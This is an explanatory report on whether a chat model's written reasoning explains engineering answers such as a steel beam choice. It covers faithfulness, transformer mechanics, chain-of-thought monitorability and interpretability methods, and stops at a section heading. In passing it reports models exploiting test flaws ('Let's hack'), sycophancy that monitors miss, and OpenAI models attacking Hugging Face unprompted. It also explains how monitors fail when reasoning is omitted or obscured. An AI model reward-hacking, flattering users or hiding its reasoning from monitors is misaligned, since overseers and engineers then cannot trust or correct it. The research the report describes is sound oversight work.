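# Explaining the reasoning of large language models in engineering decisions

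## What engineers need from an explanation, and why chat models do not readily give one

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Engineers mostly use one through a chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to draft calculations, choose components and compare designs. When an answer feeds into something that people will build, somebody must be able to give the reasons for it. The model can generate reasons on request, in good technical prose, but it is hard to tell whether those reasons produced the answer, because the computation behind the text is a very long run of arithmetic that nobody wrote as a procedure. Research on this problem is called explainability or interpretability. Engineers already have firm ideas of their own about what a written reason should look like.

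### What a design record holds

Bridge offices have set these ideas out in detail. Under the Wyoming Department of Transportation's *Bridge Design Manual* (2022), every design opens with a cover sheet that gives the edition of the bridge code, the design method, the material strengths, the names of the designer and checker, and the seal and signature of a registered engineer. Assumptions and major decisions appear immediately before the calculations that depend on them, and the decisions include the names of the people involved. Even slightly unusual formulas appear first in general form, every value has its unit, and references to the code give the article number. Designers should include even obvious steps if a reader would otherwise have to guess. The manual asks for this detail because much of the thinking behind a set of plans does not appear on the plans, and years later, when nobody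 remembers the oral instructions, the calculations are the only record of it.

Under the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Bridge Design Manual* (2025), a designer produces the calculations, a checker makes a full technical check of them, and an Engineer of Record seals and signs the final plans. The department also collects the original spreadsheets and analysis files when the design closes, which lets a later engineer rerun the calculations. Those who sign the *Calculation model design and check certificate* from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers confirm, among other things, that the data are accurate and complete, that the methods suit the problem, and that the results are consistent with the inputs.

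A decision record contains the assumptions, loads, method, code clauses, intermediate values and result, and it names the person responsible for the decision. It need not explain how the designer thought of the answer. An engineer may pick a beam size out of habit and justify it by calculation afterwards, and the record is sound if the calculation is. But a checker who finds something odd can ask the designer, and colleagues come to know the designer's habits over several jobs.

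Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* that systems engineering requires every design decision to be traceable and justified, but that language models offer little view of their internal reasoning, sources or decision paths.

### A beam, and four things to explain

Take a simply supported steel beam with a span L of 6 m and a uniform load w of 20 kN/m, with no load factors. The steel yields at a stress of 275 MPa and has a modulus of elasticity E of 210 GPa. The deflection at midspan may not exceed span/360, or 16.7 mm. The sizing takes three steps:

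- The greatest bending moment is wL²/8 = 20 × 6²/8 = 90 kNm.
- For strength, the section modulus must be at least the moment divided by the yield stress: 90 × 10⁶ Nmm / 275 N/mm², about 327 cm³.
- For stiffness, the midspan deflection is 5wL⁴/(384EI), where I is the second moment of area. Setting this equal to L/360 and solving gives I = 5 × 360 × wL³/(384E), about 9,643 cm⁴.

Stiffness is likely to govern the choice. In a symmetric section, I equals the section modulus times half the depth, so a section can exactly meet both requirements only at a depth of 2 × 9,643/327, or about 59 cm. Beams of this span are normally much shallower, and a shallower section that is stiff enough is more than strong enough. In the European section tables, for example, the IPE 300, which is 300 mm deep, has a section modulus of 557 cm³, far more than the required 327 cm³, but its second moment of area is 8,356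 cm⁴, less than the required 9,643 cm⁴. The next size up, the IPE 330, has 11,770 cm⁴, which is enough.

Suppose an engineer gives this problem to a chat model, and the model answers with the IPE 330 and the derivation above. The engineer might want any of four things explained.

- The result: does an IPE 330 carry this load within the limits? A section table and two formulas settle that, with no reference to the model at all.
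- The derivation: does each line follow from the one before, and are these the right formulas for this beam? IStructE's *Calculation models*, guidance for structural engineers who use language models, has them ask for exactly this material: the formulas, a definition of every input and output, and code references down to clause and equation number.
- The choice of assumptions: does the 20 kN/m include the beam's own weight? Does anything stop the top flange from buckling sideways? Should span/360 apply to the whole load or only to the variable part of it? Why are there no load factors? Every line of arithmetic can be right while one of these is wrong.
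- The process inside the model: what in the computation made "330" come out?

A competent reader who has the project's facts can deal with the first three from the text. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces three wrong answers that an older model, Llama-3.3 70B, gave when asked for the support reactions of simple beams. In one, the model split the load equally between the supports although the load was directly over one of them. In another, the equations were right but the model made a mistake in the algebra. In the third, the magnitudes were right but a reaction pointed down instead of up. Anyone who knows statics can find all three mistakes without knowing how a language model works.

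It is easy to move from asking about a derivation to asking about the process inside the model without noticing. *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, includes both kinds of question. One is whether an engineer can trace the model's mathematics to a published standard, which concerns the derivation. Another is whether the engineer can verify which equations the model actually used, which concerns the process inside the model and cannot be answered by checking against the standard.

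The model could have arrived at the beam's section in at least three ways. It may have computed the section. It may have recalled a usual span-to-depth ratio, such as 18, which gives a depth of 333 mm for a 6 m span, and chosen the nearest section, the IPE 330. Or it may have copied the IPE 330 from a suggestion the engineer made earlier in the conversation. The written derivation could be identical in all three cases.

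The difference does no harm on this beam, because the derivation is correct, but it can on the next one. At 40 kN/m the required second moment of area doubles to about 19,286 cm⁴, and the IPE 330 is too small. A model that computes the requirement will choose a larger section, while one that relies on the span-to-depth ratio will choose the IPE 330 again, and its derivation will have to contain an error to reach that result.

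*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives an example of a model copying an answer. The model works out in six steps that a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt includes the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may write 32 in the last step and never mention the hint. A model can also reach an answer by several routes at once. Asked for the square root of 144, it might recognise a memorised fact, run a procedure for square roots and match the question against similar ones from its training. It can then be partly true that the model computed the answer and partly true that it remembered it.

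### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction later work still uses. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. The beam derivation is equally plausible however the model arrived at the section, but it is faithful only if the model used that calculation to get it.

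Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can most easily be plausible without being faithful when a system learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a good explanation, whether or not it reflects how the system reached its decision. A chat model that justifies an answer after giving it has much the same problem.

They also rule out asking people whether the explanation looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not work either. They show this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they learn nothing from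 the highlights about how the model decided. An engineer might find such a signal useful but could not cite it in a design record as the reason for a decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of whether an explanation is faithful rest on unproved assumptions, among them that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The result of a test also depends on the choice of inputs. In the beam example, computing the ratio and recalling it give the same answer at 20 kN/m but different answers at 40 kN/m. Such tests are better at refuting an explanation than at establishing one, because proof would require checking an enormous range of inputs. Since any readable explanation is an approximation that loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful one will ever be found. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough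 to be useful for a particular task or within a particular range of inputs, which is how engineers already treat simplified formulas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of a recent tool for turning a model's internal state into text, also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and argues that a check counts only if it could refute the explanation.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" only if the stated reasoning is sound as well as accurately reported. This report follows Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an accurate report of a bad method is still faithful. For example, if a model took one-eighteenth of the span and picked the nearest section, an explanation that said so would be faithful, even though the method is poor engineering.

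"Interpretability" and "explainability" have even looser meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) describe an older custom of using "interpretability" for models a person can understand directly, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, and "explainability" for the secondary methods needed when a model is too complex for that. For language models, they distinguish local explainability, which concerns why a model gave a particular output, from mechanistic interpretability, the study of its inner workings. The question about the IPE 330 is local, and mechanistic research is one possible way to answer it.

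### How a chat model produces its next word

Why not simply look at the computation? The answer depends on what there is to look at.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model learns a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token in its vocabulary. It replaces each token in the prompt with the matching list. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

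Each layer does two jobs. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's activation by three matrices of learned numbers, or weights, to make a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, which in a chat model are the token itself and the ones before it. The better the match, the larger the share of that token's value it brings across. In the matrix form that Atakishiyev and colleagues give,

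Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and the softmax function turns each row of match scores into positive shares that add up to one. At the point where the model is about to put a load into wL²/8, attention can fetch the "20" from the prompt.

In its second job, the layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's activation by a large matrix, applies a simple function that suppresses most of the negative results, and multiplies the output by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. The layer then adds the results of both jobs to the activation and passes on the sum.

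After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called temperature. Suppose, with invented figures, that the only possible tokens after "IPE" are "330" and "300", with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5, they are 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "330" approaches 100%. The software draws one token using these probabilities, a step that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It then adds the token to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next one.

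Text that a model has already written is input to everything it writes next, so a chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer, can contribute to that answer. Once the model has written "90 kNm", for example, later tokens can use that value. But each token also depends on dozens of layers of arithmetic that the model does not write down, and some experimental models loop through their layers many times before they write anything. If a model names the IPE 330 before writing any working and derives it afterwards, the written derivation cannot have produced the choice.

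### Why looking inside is hard

Llama-3.3 70B, the model in the beam-reaction tests, has about 70 billion weights. Training adjusted them in small steps over a vast amount of text, and no programmer wrote a routine for section modulus. A finite-element program is also large, and few of its users have read its code, but people wrote its routines and named its variables, so a developer can pause it and see which stiffness matrix it is assembling. The language model's intermediate results are activations, each a list of a few thousand unlabelled numbers.

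Looking for a single neuron that represents "deflection" mostly fails, because concepts spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model uses far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. For example, two neurons define a plane, and three concepts can share it if their directions lie 120° apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives cos 120°, or −0.5, and a rule that ignores negative readings removes the error. When two concepts are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme depends on concepts seldom occurring together. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere. Barez and colleagues conclude that a step-by-step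 narrative can capture at most one of the many pathways that run through such a computation at the same time.

It is also unclear which run to explain, because the output can vary between runs. Any temperature above zero introduces chance, and small changes of wording can alter the output substantially, which Otten and colleagues call prompt brittleness. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can give different text, because computers round as they add and the order of a long sum affects its last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces the effect to providers processing many users' prompts together in a batch, whose size can change the order of summation. The arithmetic is often repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot choose which batch their prompt joins. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the rounding difference changes the chosen token only when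 the top two scores nearly tie, but after one changed token the rest of the answer can diverge.

How much this variation matters depends on the probabilities at each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it across several models and types of graphics processor, and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Reruns will agree on the section if nearly all the probability is on "330", but they may disagree if it is split between "330" and "300", with each run giving a fluent derivation of its own answer.

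Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 70B each beam problem 500 times to measure how much its answers varied. For simply supported beams, the average share of correct answers was 93.6% with a short distributed load and 87.1% with a point load. It fell to 75.8% when they combined the point load with a distributed load over the full span, and to 73.1% when the distributed load was short. Llama-3.3 dates from 2024 and today's models are far stronger, so these rates are out of date. But a single transcript is still only one sample of the answers a model could give, and an explanation of why the model wrote it may not apply to the next.

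Commercial providers also limit what engineers can examine. Atakishiyev and colleagues class GPT-5 and Gemini as proprietary, in contrast to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek-R1. Customers of a proprietary model can send and receive text, but without the weights they cannot examine its activations. Often they see only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of the chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can also put a new version behind an unchanged name, though OpenAI has offered an identifying field with each response that helps customers notice. Engineers who use their firm's own assistant may not know which model is answering, since many in-house tools are wrappers around commercial ones, according to IStructE.

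A firm can avoid most of these problems by running an open model on its own machines, where it can keep the version fixed and record every activation, but few design offices are likely to employ anyone who could interpret the recordings.

### Five views

Researchers and engineers have responded in five main ways. They disagree partly about what needs explaining. Some want an explanation of the process inside the model, while others think a sound derivation from stated assumptions is enough.

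- Read the written reasoning. On hard problems a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, so the text is usable, if imperfect, evidence of what produced it.
- Look inside the model. The text may be a story told afterwards, and only the weights and activations can show what happened.
- Experiment from outside. Change the load, or withdraw the suggested section, and see whether the answer moves as the explanation implies. This requires no access to the weights.
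- Let an explicit model make the decision. The chat model translates the request, a formula or a conventional program computes the result, and the explanation is the one that the formula or program provides.
- Check the work whatever the model says. The engineer who signs needs a calculation that stands up, and where the draft came from is secondary.

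## The view that written reasoning is usable evidence

The easiest way to find out how a model arrived at the IPE 330 is to read what it wrote before it answered. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for taking that text seriously in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They focus on misbehaviour, such as a software agent manipulating data to get a particular outcome, but their argument applies equally to choosing a beam. They accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete account of what the model did, and point out that the activations at any one layer are incomplete too. They claim that on hard enough problems some of the working has to be in the text, and that people can usually read it.

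### How written text re-enters the calculation

After the model writes "90" for the bending moment, that token enters the first layer just as it would if the engineer had typed it in the prompt. As the token passes through the layers, attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the activation can come to represent the moment in this beam rather than just a number. When the model later divides the moment by the yield stress, attention can retrieve the 90 from the position where the model wrote it.

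Raschka, who wrote a book on building reasoning models, compares this text to a scratch pad. In his example, the model has to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It writes down 5 and 5, works out that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The failed attempt is part of the calculation because the model can use it when generating later tokens.

The software keeps the keys and values that every layer produced for the earlier tokens, and attention uses them for each new token, so the whole text does not go through the layers again. The computation for a later token can therefore use the written "90" and also what the layers computed at that position, which does not appear in the text.

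### Why a long calculation has to pass through the text

In a standard transformer with L layers, the activation a(t, l) of token t after layer l depends only on activations one layer down, a(1, l−1) through a(t, l−1). A calculation step that needs the result of another must therefore happen at a higher layer, so a chain of dependent steps cannot continue past layer L. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel, but no layers. Stored keys and values do not remove the limit either, because layer 5 of a new token cannot use what layer 29 computed for an earlier token, although layer 30 can.

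The model can return a late layer's result to the first layer only by writing it down. The written token depends on a(t, L) and becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. After n written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps is about n × L layers. A model with 50 layers that writes 300 tokens before answering can therefore run through 15,000 layers in sequence, compared with 50 if it answers at once. However, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, whereas an activation contains thousands of numbers.

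The necessity argument establishes that the text of a long calculation contains information the model used, but not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models are unlikely to do this, because training on human writing leaves them with a strong tendency to use written steps much as people do. The text contains the information because of how the network is designed, but its readability is an observed feature of today's models that further training could undo.

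Whether a model needs written working depends on the calculation it carries out, and a difficult-looking problem may have a shortcut. Sizing the simply supported beam takes a few multiplications, a division and a look at a table, and a strong model may need little or no written working for it. A beam over several supports can take much longer. If the model solves it by moment distribution, a hand method that works in cycles, each cycle starts from the moments the previous one left unbalanced, so the cycles have to follow one another. But a model that has learned the published result for three equal spans under a uniform load, a moment of wL²/10 over each inner support, can skip these cycles.

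Below that level of difficulty, models can do without written reasoning but often write it down anyway. Readers depend on this tendency, which Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think out loud and consider less robust, though useful in practice. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning when exploiting a flaw in a test, and developers who review the text have caught results that came from memorisation or from bugs in the testing software. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports a larger case, in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

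### Working that comes before the answer, and working that comes after

Older chat models wrote out their working when prompted to "think step by step". That working was part of the reply, and training had shaped replies to look helpful. Today's leading models are reasoning models, which go through a further stage of training in which they write a chain of thought before an answer. The developer typically rewards only the answer, so training favours working that leads to right answers, even if it looks untidy. Korbak and colleagues argue that this makes a reasoning model's chain of thought better evidence than the step-by-step text of an older model.

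An engineer who asks a reasoning model for a beam size usually gets a worked derivation in the reply. The model has normally settled on a section in its chain of thought before it writes the derivation, so the derivation comes too late to influence the choice. The case for reading the written reasoning applies to the chain of thought, and engineers who apply it to the derivation are relying on the wrong text.

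Developers could also make the chain of thought weaker evidence. Some already experiment with rewarding it directly for being short, using valid steps or keeping to a certain style. Korbak and colleagues warn that such training may make the text reflect the model's decisions less faithfully, although it might also lead models to reason in safer ways. An engineering software firm might well want to train its assistant to set out every step as a bridge manual requires. This should be fairly harmless when applied to the reply, but applying it to the chain of thought could make the text tidier and less related to how the model chose a beam. Training the reply to please readers can also change the chain of thought somewhat, because the same weights generally produce both.

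### How much a reader can learn from the text

A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete or strictly faithful explanation, so researchers have turned to a more modest property, monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor is whoever reads the text, which in these tests is another language model. The property could be whether the model cheated, relied on a hint or followed a particular line of reasoning. The last two are close to what an engineer wants to know about the IPE 330.

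OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total, of three types:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour in the text.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
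- Outcome-property tests start from something the researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

Scores for such tests need to account for false alarms, because a monitor that always raises an alarm catches every case. OpenAI plots a measure called G-mean², which multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it passes. A monitor that always raises an alarm gets 1 × 0 = 0, while one that catches 80% of true cases and passes 90% of the others gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

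Intervention tests have a further complication, because a model given a hint may have reached the same answer without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) deals with this by using a score from an earlier benchmark, MonitorBench:

score = min( P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 )

Here X = 1 means that the researchers made the intervention, Y = 1 that the answer passed the task's check, and Z = 1 that the monitor attributed the answer to the intervention. R is the smallest share of the passing runs that the intervention must have caused. Suppose the check is whether the model answers "IPE 330", and it does so in 40% of runs normally and in 80% when the engineer has suggested that section. Then R is (80 − 40)/80, or one half. If the monitor attributes the answer to the suggestion in 30% of the runs where the model answers "IPE 330", the score is 0.3/0.5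 = 0.6. The monitor's score is not reduced for the runs in which the model would have chosen that section anyway.

OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models of 2025 fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output. Monitorability also rose with the length of the reasoning. This fits the necessity argument, since a longer chain of thought can include more of the model's working.

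Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task about sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. This matters to engineers because one who writes "I was thinking of an IPE 330" before asking for a size invites sycophancy, and the written reasoning may give little sign of it. A later section covers experiments with planted hints, which test the same weakness in more detail.

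*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways a reader can fail to get the truth from a chain of thought: the text omits necessary information, includes it in a form that is hard to follow, or states it clearly but the monitor misreads it. For the beam, the model might leave out that it took the section from the engineer's message, mention this in a cryptic fragment, or state it plainly on a page that the engineer skims. A more careful reader can correct the last problem, but no reader can recover what the text omits. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run check on two related properties, legibility and coverage, in which any capable language model rates the text using a standard prompt. A design office could run this kind of check on its own transcripts. A high rating would suggest that the text is readable and reasonably complete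 as an argument for the IPE 330, but the model may not have used that argument to choose the section.

### Whether the text is carrying less of the work

The necessity argument depends on a limit to how much a model can do between one written token and the next, and that limit is changing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tracks it by making models answer easy mathematics problems without any written working. The measure is how long a human would need for problems that a model gets right half the time. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated these times for a typical entrant in an American mathematics competition, so the absolute values are rough. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that recent frontier models have improved at solving problems without written reasoning, enough to cast doubt on whether reading that reasoning will remain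 useful.

Model size is part of the explanation. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, which leaves more room for reasoning in the activations. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could generally come close to the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computing time, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a design office that has a choice of models and is in no great hurry could use a smaller model at a high reasoning setting.

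A change in the design of the network could move the limit much faster. In a looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, the activations go through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model whose activations go through its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of processing from 22 layers' worth of weights. An experimental model with 3.5 billion weights has two layers at the start, two at the end and four in the middle that repeat as many times as whoever runs it chooses. With 8 repeats a token passes through 36 layers, and with 64 it passes through 260. The model's scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight repeats, but its scores kept rising in school mathematics and programming, which are closer to engineering calculation.

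Looping increases L in the necessity argument. A model that runs its 22 layers twice can do as many dependent steps between tokens as a model with 44 different layers, and neither writes those steps down.

The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, part of the model uses the technique, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several critics worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard on monitorability.

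Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Pachocki and Kokotajlo had both signed Korbak and colleagues' paper the year before this exchange, and they still agree on the value of readable reasoning. Pachocki described that readability as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

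Raschka explains that looping adds computation before each token and that the model can still write a chain of thought, and OpenAI monitors Astra's. Kahn's claim that the only readable output of a looped model is its final answer is therefore too strong. If Pachocki's figure is right, the argument for reading the text still applies to Astra, because doubling L from 50 to 100 does not let a model do 15,000 dependent steps without writing any of them down. It does raise the level of difficulty at which the model has to start writing, so the model will be able to do more of an engineer's routine calculations without writing them out. The argument might not hold for a model that could usefully loop hundreds of times per token.

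OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka sees nothing alarming in shorter reasoning in itself, because capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He doubts that Sol is much harder to interpret than GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative that uses 80% more tokens at similar performance. He may be right about why the reasoning is shorter, but it still gives a checker less evidence to examine.

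Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training objective that improved models' monitorability, whether or not it had previously degraded, and links the gains to improved faithfulness. How well these gains survive further training is an open question.

### What a reasoning summary leaves out

Most engineers cannot read the chain of thought. OpenAI has hidden most of it from users since o1, its first reasoning model, and chat products that display reasoning often show a summary. Companies have a commercial reason to hide the full text, since competitors can train their own models on it. There may also be a safety reason. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show the text to users, because public exposure could push developers to train the reasoning to look respectable, which might make it less informative.

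The necessity argument does not apply to a summary of the chain of thought. When the model wrote "330", it could attend to the original tokens, but the summary did not exist yet. The summary can be wrong or incomplete even if the chain of thought was a good guide to the choice.

A summary of the reasoning also tends to lose the details that would help a checker most. If the original text reads "span over 18 is 333 mm, the user mentioned an IPE 330, check stiffness, fine", a summary might say that the model considered the span and the stiffness requirement and selected a suitable section. That is accurate, but it would be just as accurate for a model that had calculated the requirement first and then gone through the section table. The summary omits the rule of thumb, the engineer's own suggestion, and every intermediate value that a checker could have compared with the final derivation.

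Asking the model afterwards is only a partial substitute for reading its original reasoning. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, made four of its reasoning models easier to monitor, especially when the original reasoning was brief. But the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question and not the chain of thought behind it. An engineer who asks, "Did you just take my suggestion?" normally sees only the reply.

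Some people can read a model's full reasoning. Anthropic gave METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning to test it before release. Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1, two of the outside models in OpenAI's comparison, provide their full chains of thought. For a design office that wants to use written reasoning as evidence, access to the original text should be a criterion in choosing a model.

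### Reading the beam derivation

Suppose the engineer has the full chain of thought for the beam. The model calculates that the beam needs a second moment of area of 9,643 cm⁴. It checks the IPE 300, which has 8,356 cm⁴, and rejects it. It moves to the IPE 330, adds the beam's own weight of about 0.48 kN/m, recalculates the requirement as 9,875 cm⁴ and keeps the section, which has 11,770 cm⁴. It begins its reply only after these steps.

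This is fairly good evidence that the calculation contributed to the choice. The model wrote down the required value before it named a section, so it could use the value to choose one. It also rejected an IPE 300, which suggests that it didn't simply apply the span-to-depth rule, since that rule gives 333 mm and leads straight to the IPE 330. But the problem is easy enough that a strong model could have settled on a section before writing anything, so the engineer is relying on the model's propensity to write its reasoning down rather than a need to do so. If the problem required a long calculation on an irregular structure, with no shortcut, the same kind of text would be stronger evidence.

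A factor's presence in the written reasoning is stronger evidence than its absence. If the model writes that it is taking one-eighteenth of the span, the engineer has good reason to believe the rule played a part, and should expect problems at 40 kN/m. If the model never mentions the engineer's earlier suggestion, that is weak evidence that the suggestion had no effect, and OpenAI's monitors did badly on sycophancy.

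An engineer who sees only the derivation in the reply, or a summary of the reasoning, can conclude much less about how the model reached its answer. A checker can still go through the derivation line by line, and if it is correct it can go into the design record. However, it gives no assurance that the model will size the next beam the same way.

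## The view that the explanation must come from inside the model

A model can write the same beam derivation whether it calculated the section, used a rule of thumb or copied a suggestion. The activations that led to "330" would differ in each case, and anyone who has the weights can record all of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability conclude that people can establish what produced an answer only by examining the internal computation. A chain of thought may be good evidence about that computation, but someone still has to check it against the activations.

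Researchers can also run experiments on a network that they cannot run on a human designer. They can alter one activation, keep everything else fixed, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. But the recorded activations have no labels, so most of the field's effort has gone into turning them into units that a person can read.

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

Single neurons make poor units because of superposition, the overlapping storage of many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to separate them. It takes the activation x from one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary with far more entries than x has numbers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the two steps in this form:

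encode: fᵢ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

decode: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The direction of feature i is dᵢ, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training on a large set of recorded activations adjusts the weights W, the offsets b and c, and the directions to make this total small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature, so most features end up at zero, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k features with the highest scores.

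The earlier example of three concepts sharing two neurons shows both the method and its weakness. Suppose the rows of W are the three directions, and b and c are zero. When only one concept is active, decoding returns the original activation exactly. When two are active at strength 1, the autoencoder picks the right two features but gives each a strength of 0.5. The decoded activation is half as long as the original, so the squared error is 0.25.

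This training does not name the features, so researchers, or a language model they use, read the passages in which a feature is most active and guess what those passages have in common.

### Building an attribution graph

An autoencoder lists the concepts active at one layer, but it doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore build a replacement model, in which readable features replace the neurons. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's neurons instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which 235 were active at a typical token.

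They then fit the replacement to one prompt. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, the researchers add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention shares at the values the real model used. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. If feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight w, the line between them in the graph has the strength

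A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

and the score of t, before its threshold, is the sum of the lines coming in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "a number ending in 6" is active at 2 and has a weight of 0.5, that one for "a number ending in 9" is active at 3 with a weight of 0.4, and that an error node contributes −0.2. The receiving feature scores 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.0, and a reader can see where each part came from.

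Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A pruning step keeps the nodes and lines that most affect the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes, and the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Researchers test it by suppressing or swapping a group of features in the real model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin", and the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with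 those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct line from Dallas to Austin, so the model was working out the answer and using a shortcut at the same time. A model asked to size a beam could likewise both calculate its stiffness and remember a usual depth.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

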